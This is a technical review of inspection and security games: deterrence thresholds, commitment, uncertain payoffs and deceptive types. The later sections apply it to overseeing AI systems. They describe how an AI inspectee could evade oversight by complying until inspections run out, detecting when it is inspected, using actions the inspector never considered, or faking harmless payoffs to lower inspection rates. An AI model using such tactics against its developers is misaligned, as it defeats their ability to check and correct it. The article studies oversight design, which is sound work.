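# Inspection games when the inspector does not know the inspectee's payoffs, actions or abilities

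## What an inspection game is and what the inspector must know

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party, the inspector, checks whether another, the inspectee, follows a set of rules. The inspectee may gain from breaking them. The inspector has a limited budget and cannot check everything, so it has to decide when and where to look, and the inspectee considers those limits when deciding whether to break the rules. Researchers have applied the model to arms treaties, tax audits, environmental rules and fare evasion on public transport.

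The subject dates from the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce a random inspection plan in advance. The main survey is a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), *Inspection games*, which covers arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the arms-control work into three phases. Studies in the first, from about 1961 to 1968, dealt with test bans. The second, until about 1985, centred on the Non-Proliferation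 Treaty and introduced statistics, because the treaty's inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material and must allow for measurement errors. The third saw treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, as well as what many considered the failure of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

The central result of the theory is that a rational inspectee does best to comply if the inspector inspects at random and often enough, and if being caught in a violation harms the inspectee. The required frequency may be far less than constant inspection. To work it out, the inspector must know what the inspectee wants, what it can do and how well it reasons. The inspectee must also be unable to foresee the inspections. How much of the result still holds when the inspector lacks these facts depends on where each one enters the calculation.

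### The basic game

The inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the inspectee chooses whether to comply or violate, each without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. The inspectee's payoff is 0 for complying, b for an undetected violation, and −L for a detected one. If there is a violation, an inspection detects it with probability d. Each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by c, and each undetected violation lowers it by the harm H. A detected violation does no harm, assuming the inspector stops it in time.

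| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | inspectee 0, inspector −c | inspectee (1 − d)b − dL, inspector −c − (1 − d)H |
| Inspector does not inspect | inspectee 0, inspector 0 | inspectee b, inspector −H |

The running example has b = 1, L = 4 and d = 1, so an inspection never misses. The inspector has c = 1 and H = 10.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never inspects, the inspectee violates and gains 1. If the inspectee always violates, the inspector prefers to inspect, since paying 1 saves 10. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee prefers to comply, and if the inspectee always complies, the inspector prefers not to inspect, which restarts the cycle. The same cycle appears in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), which sets out a general version of the game where the inspector also collects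 the fine.

The solution is for the players to randomise. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, for instance "inspect one day in five, chosen by lot". The realised draw is the action selected on a given day, as distinct from the probabilities used to select it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, mixed or not, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

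Let the inspector inspect with probability q. An inspectee that violates then runs a risk qd of detection, so its expected payoff is

(1 − qd)b − qdL = b − qd(b + L).

Compliance pays 0. Violating is therefore the worse choice as soon as the expression falls below 0, which happens when q exceeds

q = b / (d(b + L)).

The deterrence threshold is the lowest inspection rate at which violating no longer has a positive expected payoff. In the running example it is 1 / (1 × 5), or 20%. At an inspection rate of 25%, violating has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, so the inspectee complies. At 15%, the expected payoff is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, so it violates.

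Weaker inspections raise the threshold quickly. If an inspection finds only half of the violations, the inspector needs a rate of 40%. If it finds one in five, the rate must be 100%, and if it finds fewer, no inspection rate deters violations. Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume a corresponding condition in their game, that the expected fine under inspection exceeds the expected gain. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) reaches the same condition for arms control, stated as a ceiling on the chance that a violation escapes notice. In the notation used here, the ceiling is 1 / (1 + b/L), or 80% with b = 1 and L = 4.

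If neither side announces its strategy, the inspectee still violates some of the time in equilibrium. The inspector inspects at exactly 20%, which leaves the inspectee indifferent between violating and complying, and the inspectee violates at the rate that leaves the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. An inspection costs c and saves dH if there is a violation, so the violation rate is c/(dH), or 10%. The inspector loses 1 per round on average, whether it inspects at a cost of 1 or does not inspect and suffers harm of 10 one time in ten.

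The violation rate does not depend on the penalty L. Raising L from 4 to 9 lowers the inspection rate from 20% to 10%, but the inspectee violates as often as before. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) treats this as the game's central paradox. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player's options equally good, so a harsher penalty for the inspectee changes how often the inspector inspects.

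### Why it helps the inspector to commit

Commitment, or inspector leadership, means that the inspector announces an inspection rate and binds itself to it before the inspectee acts. If the inspector announces a rate of 25%, the inspectee complies because it now faces a known risk. The inspector inspects a quarter of the time and suffers no violations, so its expected loss falls from 1 to 0.25. The inspectee is no worse off, since its expected payoff was also 0 in the equilibrium without commitment.

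von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves the general version. Where the inspector would rather see compliance than violation at the threshold rate, it does strictly better by committing to that rate than in the equilibrium without commitment, and the inspectee's payoff stays the same. At exactly 20% the inspectee is indifferent and could in principle violate. Von Stengel's argument is that it complies, because the inspector could otherwise announce a rate a hair above 20% and remove the doubt. In the example a margin of five percentage points costs the inspector 0.05 per round, which looks cheap.

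The inspector must be bound to its announced inspection probabilities. Once the inspectee complies, every inspection costs 1 and finds nothing, so an inspector free to change its mind would stop inspecting, and an inspectee that foresaw this would violate. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides in each period whether the inspector inspects, with probabilities the inspectee can verify. The inspectee cannot make a similar commitment because, as Maschler points out, it has already promised to obey and cannot threaten by announcing that it will break its word. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, find this asymmetry reasonable for arms control. In practice, various international safeguards systems do notify the inspectee of their procedures, as Avenhaus and Okada (1992) report in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*.

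False alarms give the inspector a second reason to announce. Avenhaus considers an inspector for whom inspections are free. If inspections never accuse an innocent party, compliance can be an equilibrium without any announcement, as long as they detect violations often enough. If inspections sometimes produce false alarms, compliance cannot be an equilibrium without an announcement, because inspecting an inspectee that always complies can only produce false alarms, so the inspector prefers not to inspect. Compliance becomes an equilibrium again if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces how sensitive its test will be.

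The result is weaker when the inspector has a fixed stock of inspections, as in Dresher's original problem. The running example can be put into von Stengel's multi-period game, with three periods, one inspection, one intended violation and an inspectee that sees each inspection as it happens. The inspector's best plan is to use its inspection in the first period with probability 1/7, in the second with probability 1/7 and in the last with probability 5/7. With commitment, the inspectee complies as long as the inspection is still to come. But with probability 2/7 the inspector uses it before the last period, and the inspectee then violates without risk of being caught. So an inspector with too few inspections to deter violations through the last period cannot prevent all of them, even when it knows everything about the inspectee.

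### What went into the 20%

Four pieces of knowledge about the inspectee stand behind the claim that a 25% rate deters.

Only the ratio of the payoffs b and L matters, since the threshold equals 1 / (d(1 + L/b)). An inspector that misjudges the ratio misjudges the threshold. The formula also assumes that complying has a payoff of 0. Suppose instead that one inspection in four wrongly accuses a compliant inspectee, and that a false accusation gives it a payoff of −4, the same as a true one. Complying then has an expected payoff of −q, violating has one of 1 − 5q, and the threshold rises to 25%. The announced rate no longer exceeds the threshold, although b and L have not changed.

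A player's action set is the list of everything it could do in the game. The inspectee's list here has two entries, and the inspector knows the detection probability d for the only kind of violation on it. Richer models still have a list, but a longer one. In Avenhaus and Okada's example, the inspectee tries to divert nuclear material over several stages and may split the amount among them as it likes. The inspector designs its test against the split that is hardest to detect. But the total amount is fixed in advance and known to both players, and diverting material is the only possible violation. The formula has no d for an unmodelled action, one that the inspectee has but the inspector's list lacks, and in practice its d may be close to 0.

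Inferring "the inspectee complies" from "violating pays −0.25" assumes that the inspectee computes its best response, or at least behaves as if it did. Kolokoltsov and colleagues, and later Ishikawa and Fontanari, instead model a population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing better. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, which has no announced inspection rate, the shares of violators and active inspectors circle around the equilibrium without settling on it when populations are very large. In finite populations, chance eventually leads to either everyone violating or no one violating. A higher penalty L then makes the end of crime more likely, as intuition suggests. When inspectors are extremely rare, however, the penalty has no influence, and the outcome depends on how common violation was at the start. These results come from simulated imitators and say little about real inspectees,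 but they show that the standard results depend partly on how the inspectee chooses, and that changing this can alter a penalty's effect.

The rate q is the inspectee's risk only if the inspectee cannot find out whether an inspection will take place before it acts. An inspectee that knows the rate is 25% but also knows that today is not an inspection day faces no risk today. Avenhaus gives the example of Munich, where in 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. The inspection rate implied by the fare and the fine is the fare divided by the fine, and the actual Munich figures roughly matched it. If passengers had behaved as in equilibrium, fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that one reason for the shortfall is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before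 the check begins.

All four also rest on the assumption that the inspectee loses something when a violation is detected. If L = 0, the threshold becomes 1/d, so even if inspections never miss, the inspector must inspect every time just to reduce the inspectee's gain from violating to zero.

Each of these assumptions is harder to justify when the inspectee is an AI system and the inspector is its developers or a weaker system. Developers shape such a system by training rather than by specifying its payoffs, so they have to infer b and L from its behaviour, and "payoff" here is shorthand for which outcomes the behaviour favours. A system more capable than its inspector may have ways to violate that the inspector has never considered. It may not weigh expected payoffs at all, or it may weigh them more accurately and further ahead than the inspector does, for example by complying until the inspections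 run out, as in the three-period game above. It may also notice signs that an inspection is under way. As for L, a fare dodger pays a fine and a state may face sanctions, while developers who catch an AI system can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down. These measures deter the system only to the extent that its choices reflect a tendency to avoid them. Losing access ends the chance of later violations, which may be penalty enough for a system that values those chances, but the inspector would have to know that the system values them.

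### Deterrence guarantees and loss bounds

Everything so far has aimed at a deterrence guarantee, a proof that the inspectee will choose not to violate. A loss bound is a different kind of result: a proof that the inspector's expected loss stays below some figure whatever the inspectee does. Suppose the inspectee violates every time, for whatever reason. Each violation escapes detection with probability 1 − qd, so the expected harm is

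(1 − qd)H.

At the announced rate of 25%, with d = 1 and H = 10, the bound on harm is 7.5 per round out of a possible 10, and the inspections add 0.25. Under the deterrence guarantee, the same policy would limit harm to zero. Without that guarantee, the inspector would have to inspect 90% of the time to lower the bound to 1.

The threshold b / (d(b + L)) does not depend on the inspector's own losses, and the bound (1 − qd)H does not depend on what the inspectee wants or how well it reasons. The bound holds even if the inspectee knows which occasions will be inspected, because it can then do at most H in harm on each uninspected occasion and an average of (1 − d)H on each inspected one, which is no more than constant violation does. The inspector still needs to know d and H, which depend on the actions available to the inspectee. If inspections cannot detect some violation, the loss can rise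 back to H, and if some violation is more harmful than any on the inspector's list, the bound no longer holds. In many models, following Maschler, a detected violation is also a loss because it means the inspection regime has failed, and the bound then needs an extra term.

An inspector that cares only about the worst case plays its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case result. In the running example, that means inspecting every time and losing 1 per round. Committing to inspect 25% of the time loses only 0.25, so reliable knowledge of the inspectee is worth 0.75 per round to this inspector. The gap extends beyond this example, since von Stengel shows that in his multi-period game the maximin strategy always requires a higher inspection rate than the deterrent strategy. An inspector with a tight budget may be unable to afford the maximin rate, in which case the only guarantee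 of much value is deterrence, which requires knowledge of the inspectee.

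## When the inspectee's payoffs are unknown

Suppose the inspector in the running example believes that an undetected violation is worth b = 1 to the inspectee, but the true value is b = 3. The deterrence threshold b / (d(b + L)) is then 3/7, about 43%, not the 20% the inspector calculated. The inspector announces a 25% inspection probability, thinking this is safely above the threshold. Violating has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, so the inspectee violates every time. The inspector expected to lose 0.25 per round but loses 7.75 on average, of which 7.5 is harm.

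The loss does not creep up as the error grows. Solving the threshold formula for b gives the inspectees that a rate q deters, namely those with

b < qdL / (1 − qd).

Inspecting 25% of the time deters violations only if b is no more than 4/3. At that rate, the inspector loses 0.25 per round if b = 1.3 but 7.75 if b = 1.4. Overestimating b does less harm. An inspector who prepares for b = 3 when the truth is b = 1 inspects 43% of the time when 20% would have been enough, and loses an extra 0.23 per round. With these numbers, an unsure inspector should rather overestimate b than underestimate it.

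| Announced rate | Deters inspectees with b below | Loss per round if the inspectee complies | Loss per round if it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.25 | 7.75 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| 75% | 12 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 90% | 36 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 396 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

The same mistake also hurts the inspector in the game with three periods, one inspection and one intended violation. The plan for b = 1 used the inspection in the three periods with probabilities 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7, and the inspectee waited until the inspection was gone. An inspectee with b = 3 has no reason to wait, because violating at once has an expected payoff of 2 and waiting for the second period does no better. Either way, the inspector catches it only one time in seven. Under the correct plan for b = 3, with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13, the inspectee waits again, and the chance of an undetected violation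 falls from 86% to 46%.

Not knowing the other side's payoffs hurts only the inspector. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) study security games, which are closely related to inspection games. In a security game, a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one. They point out that the defender must know the attacker's payoffs to work out its best commitment, while the attacker only has to observe that commitment. The inspector therefore benefits from commitment only to the extent that it knows the inspectee's payoffs.

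### Putting probabilities on the payoffs

Game theorists call a full set of payoffs the inspectee's type. An inspector that cannot tell which type it faces may still be able to say how likely each one is, and can then choose the rate with the lowest expected loss:

cq + (1 − qd)H × (probability that the inspectee's threshold lies above q).

If the inspectee is one of two types, b = 1 or b = 3, an inspection rate of 20% deters only the first, and a rate of 43% deters both. The lower rate saves 0.23 on inspections but loses 8 if the inspectee is the second type, so it is better only if the second type has a probability below about 3%. Because harm is ten times the cost of an inspection here, even a small suspicion that the inspectee is the second type justifies the higher rate.

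A third type with b = 36 would have a threshold of 90%. Deterring it raises the inspection cost from 0.43 to 0.90, while not deterring it adds 5.71 times its probability to the inspector's expected cost. If the inspector gives this type a probability of 5%, its best plan is to keep inspecting 43% of the time and let this type violate in every round. At 10%, its best plan is to inspect 90% of the time.

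The method guarantees deterrence only for the types the inspector decided were worth deterring. That decision depends on the probability of the rare, greedy types, about which there is usually the least evidence. Assuming that the probabilities are known is reasonable where a record exists. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of poachers, whose gains follow black-market prices for wildlife products, so a conservation agency can survey past prices. Nobody has a comparable record for a new kind of inspectee, so the probabilities are guesses, and the inspection rate calculated from them looks more precise than it is.

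Not knowing the inspectee's payoffs can also make the best plan harder to compute. An inspector choosing a single rate only has to compare the thresholds of the various types. With many sites to guard, finding the best plan against several types is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Korzhyk and colleagues add that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, even a good approximation cannot be found efficiently in general, and that the known algorithms are practical only for small security games.

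### Bounds instead of probabilities

*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) models an inspector who knows only a lowest and a highest value for each of the inspectee's payoffs. The inspector chooses the plan with the best result in the worst case those bounds allow. Security agencies already used game models to schedule checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, air marshals on flights and Coast Guard patrols. Some targets are clearly more attractive to terrorists than others, but it is hard to say exactly how much a terrorist values each one. With this model, the experts who supply the numbers need to give only a range.

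In the inspection game, suppose the inspector knows only that b lies between 1 and 3 and L between 3 and 4. The highest possible threshold is then 3 / (3 + 3), so any inspection rate above 50% deters the inspectee as long as these bounds are correct. If the true values are b = 1 and L = 4, the inspector spends 0.3 more per round than necessary.

Bounds also help when deterrence is impossible. Suppose the inspectee loses nothing if caught (L = 0), so it is certain to violate and the inspector can only influence where. There are two sites and one inspection per round. An undetected violation does harm of 10 at either site, and is worth between 3 and 5 to the inspectee at site A and between 1 and 2 at site B. If the inspector covers A 60% of the time, the inspectee can expect at least 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 at A and at most 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 at B. If coverage of A is slightly below 60%, the inspectee therefore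 prefers A whatever its exact payoffs are, and the inspector's expected harm is about 4.

An inspector with no information would split its effort evenly and suffer an expected harm of 5. If it knew the payoffs were exactly 4 and 1.5, it could cover A almost 73% of the time and suffer only 2.7. But if it planned for those figures and the true payoffs were 3 and 2, the inspectee would go to B and the harm would be 7.3. Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithm applies this reasoning to many targets. It discards each target that cannot be the inspectee's best choice under any payoffs within the bounds, then guards against the worst of the rest. Its running time grows only with the square of the number of targets. In their experiments, it was also faster and gave better plans than earlier methods when the inspector knew a distribution over the payoffs and used intervals to approximate it.

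Many inspections unfold over time, so the inspectee can respond in more complicated ways. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, extend the idea to games with several moves. Their robust plan maximises the inspector's payoff in the worst case, in which the inspectee has the permitted payoffs least favourable to the inspector and responds as well as it can. They rejected a stricter definition, which requires one response to be best for the inspectee under all permitted payoffs, because such a plan often does not exist. When each payoff is known only to lie within bounds, the program that computes the robust plan has the same order of size as the one for known payoffs.

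In the three-period game, the plan designed for b = 3 makes every inspectee with b between 1 and 3 wait until the inspection has been used. If b = 1, the chance of an undetected violation is 46% under this plan, compared with 29% under a plan made for that type.

The approach is harder to apply when several inspectors act independently. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, note that an attacker facing a well-designed defence is usually indifferent between several targets, since otherwise the defenders would move guards away from the ones it dislikes. If the defenders are slightly wrong about its payoffs, it may attack a different target than they expect, which can drastically change the result for each of them. The worst case is also no longer well defined, because the attack that is worst for one defender may suit another.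 Mutzari and his co-authors replace the attacker's exact best response with a probabilistic one, in which it rarely picks a clearly inferior target, and prove that approximate equilibria then exist that are robust to small errors about payoffs.

### With no bound on the gain

If the inspector cannot put an upper limit on b, it cannot be sure that any inspection rate below 100% will deter violations. An inspectee with b = 400, for example, still violates when the rate is 99%. If each inspection finds only 80% of violations, even inspecting every time deters only inspectees with b below 16.

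The loss bound (1 − qd)H does not depend on the inspectee's payoffs, so the right-hand column of the table holds for any inspectee. The inspector can still use its maximin strategy, which it computes from its own payoffs and the detection probability.

How much an inspector loses by not knowing the inspectee's payoffs depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. Korzhyk and colleagues recall that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the maximin strategy and the best commitment are equally good. The inspector then loses nothing by ignoring the inspectee's payoffs, because its own payoffs determine them. Security games are generally not zero-sum. In one of their examples, three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender gains different amounts from catching it at each. Covering each target a third of the time holds the attacker's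 payoff as low as possible, whereas the defender's maximin plan covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

In the running example, the inspector and the inspectee both prefer compliance to a violation detected by an expensive inspection. An inspector who knows b and L can use this shared preference to gain an extra 0.75 per round, which an inspector with no bound on b forgoes.

Whether an upper bound on b is believable depends on what b includes. For a fare dodger, b is the price of the ticket. If an inspectee could use one undetected violation to gain further opportunities, such as money or access to other systems, b includes the value of everything that follows. A more capable AI system can do more with the same violation, so a bound estimated for one model may be too low for its successor.

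### Learning the payoffs from behaviour

An inspector that meets the same inspectee repeatedly could try to learn its payoffs by announcing different inspection rates and watching how it responds. In the running example with b = 3, the inspector might begin at 50%, where the inspectee complies, and then drop to 25%, where it violates. At 37.5% it violates again, and at 43.75% it complies. After these four announcements, the inspector knows that the threshold lies between 37.5% and 43.75%, so b lies between 2.4 and 3.1.

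The inspectee commits a violation in two of the four rounds, and the inspector's expected loss over all four is about 15.3, against 4 for constant inspection. After that, the inspector inspects 43.75% of the time and loses 0.56 less per round than under constant inspection, so it needs about 20 more rounds to make up the difference. This calculation assumes that the inspector eventually hears about every violation. If it learns only from the violations it catches, it needs four rounds on average at 25% to catch the first one.

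Researchers have published algorithms of this general kind since at least 2009, for games with many more options on each side. Gan and colleagues observe that all of these algorithms treat the inspectee's responses as truthful. They show why this matters with an example in which a conservation agency can patrol one of two areas and a poacher chooses one to enter. The poacher loses 1 if caught. A poacher of type A gains 3 from area 1 and 1/3 from area 2, and a poacher of type B gains 1 from either. The agency gains about 1 from a capture and loses 1 from a successful raid.

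Against type A, the agency's best plan is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the poacher an expected payoff of 0 and the agency 0.5. Against type B, its best plan is to split patrols evenly, which gives both sides 0. If the agency infers the type from past behaviour and then uses the best plan against that type, a type A poacher can gain by behaving exactly like type B. The agency cannot tell the two types apart, so it splits its patrols evenly. The poacher then raids area 1 for an expected payoff of 1, and the agency's payoff falls to 0.

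The agency can remove the incentive to imitate type B by keeping both plans but tilting the even split very slightly, so that a true type B prefers area 2. A type A poacher that still imitates type B must then raid area 2 too, where it can expect a loss. The agency then loses 0.005 against real type B poachers but recovers nearly all of the 0.5 it lost against type A.

Gan and colleagues prove that even getting reasonably near the best such policy is NP-hard when there are many types, although the problem is tractable for a small, fixed number of types. The inspector can always use one plan for every type, which gives no type a reason to imitate another. The best truthful policy therefore does at least as well as the best single plan against the whole population, so an inspector that accounts for imitation never has to do worse than the Bayesian inspector.

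### How far a false type can mislead the inspector

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, drop the restriction to a fixed list of types and let the inspectee imitate any payoffs. They show that some set of faked payoffs leads the inspector to a given outcome if and only if that outcome gives the inspector at least its maximin value, which is the most it can guarantee itself however the inspectee responds. The inspectee behaves as if it would answer every plan except the one it wants the inspector to choose with whatever response hurts the inspector most. This works unless the inspector has a plan that guarantees it more than the inspectee's preferred outcome would give it.

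In one example, each player has two options. The inspector gets 1 if both choose their first option and 0 otherwise. The inspectee's second option gives it a sure amount, say 0.1. Its first option gives it 1 if the inspector plays its second option and 0 otherwise. If the inspectee is honest, the inspector can play its first option 90% of the time and the inspectee will still choose its own first option, so the inspector gets 0.9 and the inspectee 0.1. If the inspectee acts as though the sure amount were 1, the inspector concludes that the inspectee will choose its first option only if the inspector always plays its second. The inspectee then gets 1 and the inspector gets 0, the inspector's maximin value.

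Checking whether the responses fit some payoffs does not help the inspector detect the deception, since Birmpas and colleagues prove that the inspectee can reach every one of these outcomes with responses that do. The inspectee can also compute the best such responses quickly. Designing a policy against deception is NP-hard in the model of Gan and colleagues, which suggests that the inspector has the harder computational problem, though the two set-ups differ.

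In the basic inspection game, however, permanently faking its payoffs gains the inspectee nothing. The inspector's maximin value is −1. Any outcome in which the inspectee violates while the inspection rate is below 100% gives the inspector less than that, so faking cannot produce it. In every achievable outcome, the inspectee either complies, for a payoff of 0, or violates under constant inspection, for a payoff of −4. With false alarms, faking gains the inspectee a little, and the inspector may benefit too. If one in four inspections of a compliant inspectee wrongly accuses it, an inspectee with b = 3 faces an inspection rate of 50% when honest and 25% when it passes for b = 1. Both sides are better off with fewer inspections. Gan and colleagues give a similar example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower's deception raises both payoffs.

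The danger is that the inspectee may stop pretending. Both papers assume that it keeps responding according to its false type. An inspectee in the running example could instead behave as if violations were worth nothing to it until the inspector concluded that inspections were unnecessary. A single violation would then gain it 3 with certainty and do harm of 10. The maximin floor that Birmpas and colleagues derive would not protect the inspector, who chose the inspection rate expecting a response that the inspectee no longer gives.

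An inspector can limit the expected harm from a sudden violation by never letting its inspection rate fall below a fixed minimum, whatever it learns. The minimum is chosen to bound the loss. With a minimum of 50%, the expected harm is 5 instead of 10. The inspector must then keep paying for inspections that seem pointless for as long as the inspectee behaves well.

### Trained inspectees

Developers of AI systems set the rewards in training as well as the inspections, so they have some control over the payoffs they would otherwise have to estimate. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use this in a game between two language models. One, the solver, writes code or abstains. The other, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the code. The solver receives a reward r_A if it behaves well or escapes an audit, and a lower reward r_M if an audit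 exposes misbehaviour. It also gains an extra amount Ω from misbehaving, for instance because earlier training favoured plausible answers over admissions of ignorance. In equilibrium the audit rate is

Ω / (r_A − r_M).

This is the earlier threshold in different notation. It is 20% when Ω = 1 and the reward gap is 5. The earlier paradox also applies here, because the solver's equilibrium rate of misbehaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards.

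The designer picks r_A and r_M but cannot observe Ω, which varies from prompt to prompt and over the course of training. The designer also cannot predict how the two models will adapt to new rewards. Agarwal and colleagues therefore do not estimate the solver's payoffs. Their procedure picks one of eight reward profiles, trains both models under it for a while, scores their behaviour on held-out problems and uses the score to pick the next profile. The score is 1 for correct code that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error the auditor misses.

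They tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, over 80 rounds of training. The solver submitted wrong code in 61.9% of all samples at the start and 28.6% at the end. The final share was about 60% under two fixed reward schemes, and 62.2% when they trained the solver alone. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming tasks, the share of wrong submissions was 56.8%, against 84% for the simpler fixed scheme. But the solver abstained so often that it solved fewer of those tasks than the model trained under the simpler scheme, and by the designer's own scoring it did worse than the untrained model. They trained each method only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

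The experiment is evidence that a designer can steer a learner without knowing its payoffs if two conditions hold. First, the designer must find out afterwards what the learner did, which is easy in coding because the designer can run the code against tests. Second, the learner's behaviour under a reward profile must accurately show how it will behave if the designer keeps that profile. The set-up gives the solver no reason to look beyond the current rewards, and Agarwal and colleagues say they use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely.

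A solver that understood the search could do what the type A poacher does. It could perform badly under the profiles it disliked and well under one that left it room to misbehave, so that the search would settle on that one. The experiment did not test such a solver, so it does not address the problem that Gan and colleagues and Birmpas and colleagues describe.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct proposal to apply security games to AI oversight. It suggests three uses. An auditor could randomly choose which human feedback to recheck, since corrupting as little as 1 to 5% of it can noticeably change a model's behaviour. An organisation could divide its limited reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law before it releases a model. A company running several models could decide which to trust with which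 tasks.

Kim and colleagues' paper is a proposal without experiments, and its lists of open problems repeatedly mention payoffs. To assign payoffs in the feedback case, the auditor would need to know how much damage each corrupted item does to the finished model, and would have to estimate this from noisy data while annotators may be colluding. In deployment, the risks of each model on each task are often unknown, and developers would have to learn them while the system is running. Unlike an airport's terminals, the tasks people give to language models do not form a fixed list, and Kim and colleagues expect the payoffs to shift quickly as models interact.

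Their attackers are mostly people, such as malicious annotators or users, which they present as an advantage because it avoids attributing agency to the model. Methods that use probabilities or bounds can be applied to people, at least, because investigators know roughly what motivates fraud and sabotage. In some of their examples, the attacker represents the worst possible failure rather than a person. Such an attacker has no payoffs to estimate, so the best the defender can do is limit its loss with a maximin plan.

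## When the inspectee reasons better than the inspector assumed

An inspector that knows the inspectee's payoffs can work out what a perfect reasoner would do, but people often misjudge probabilities, miss good options or choose carelessly. An inspector that can predict these mistakes can inspect less where it expects them, but only as long as the inspectee keeps making them.

The usual model of imperfect reasoning is quantal response, in which the inspectee picks better options more often but not always. If U_i is its expected payoff from option i, it picks that option with probability

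e^(λU_i) / (e^(λU_1) + e^(λU_2) + …),

where the sum covers all its options. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the inspectee chooses at random, and as λ grows its choices approach those of an exact reasoner.

In the basic inspection game, this means that violations fall gradually as the inspection rate rises, instead of stopping abruptly at the deterrence threshold. At the announced rate of 25%, the expected payoff is −0.25 for violating and 0 for complying. An inspectee with λ = 1 still violates 44% of the time, while a better reasoner with λ = 20 violates less than 1% of the time. Better reasoning therefore makes the inspectee easier to deter as long as the rate is actually above the threshold, but it hurts an inspector whose plan relies on the inspectee's mistakes.

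One such plan is for a game with two sites and one inspection per round, which always detects a violation at the inspected site. An undetected violation does harm of 10 at site A and 5 at site B. The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation at either site and loses nothing from a detected one, so it violates somewhere in every round. If the inspector covers A with probability x and B otherwise, the inspectee's expected payoff is 1 − x from violating at A and x from violating at B.

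Against an exact reasoner, the inspector should cover A just over half the time. The inspectee then slightly prefers B, and the expected harm is 2.5. An inspectee with λ = 0.5 hardly notices the difference and goes to A about half the time, which raises the harm to 3.75. The best plan against this inspectee covers A 93% of the time and lowers the expected harm to 3.09. B is then almost always open, but the inspectee still mistakenly goes to A in 39% of rounds, where an inspection nearly always catches it.

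### Planning for human mistakes

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested whether people's mistakes are regular enough to plan around. The 218 participants played 2,960 games modelled on security at Los Angeles airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and the player chose one door to open. Players knew the reward and penalty at every door. Depending on the condition, they had also watched the pirates for 0, 5 or 20 rounds, or knew the exact guarding probabilities. Most players were engineering students. Players started with 8 dollars and won or lost 15 cents per point.

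One of the plans for the guards was the theoretical optimum against a perfect reasoner, computed with the algorithm the airport was using. Pita and colleagues' own plan allowed for human error by assuming that people pull the probabilities they observe towards an even spread, a bias psychologists call anchoring. It also assumed that people may settle for any door within 2.5 points of the best one, which left three or four candidates, and it guarded against the one that would be worst for the guards. One version of this plan lost an average of 0.33 points per game, compared with 2.19 for the theoretical optimum, when people knew the guarding probabilities and the payoffs were those where a departure from perfect play could hurt the guards most.

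The advantage depended on the payoffs. In one set of payoffs, where departures from perfect play did less damage, the theoretical optimum beat every alternative when players knew the probabilities, although Pita and colleagues later found settings for their plan that did better. In another set, where one side's gain was exactly the other's loss, allowing for careless choices changed nothing.

Pita and colleagues assumed that players who had seen no guards would treat every door as equally likely to be guarded, so they put all the guards on the few doors that would look best to such a player. Most players chose those doors, and this was the only plan under which the guards gained on average. A player who had guessed the plan could have opened one of the other doors at little risk.

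Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, ran a similar game with eight gates and three guards on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players saw the probability of a guard at each gate. In one game, gate 1 had a guard 59% of the time and gave players 8 points if unguarded and −3 if guarded, an expected payoff of about 1.5. Plans based on quantal response gave the defender significantly better results than Pita and colleagues' plan, until then the best performer against people. A variant gave extra weight to the least guarded gate, on the theory that people are drawn to the option most likely to succeed, and in some games it did better still.

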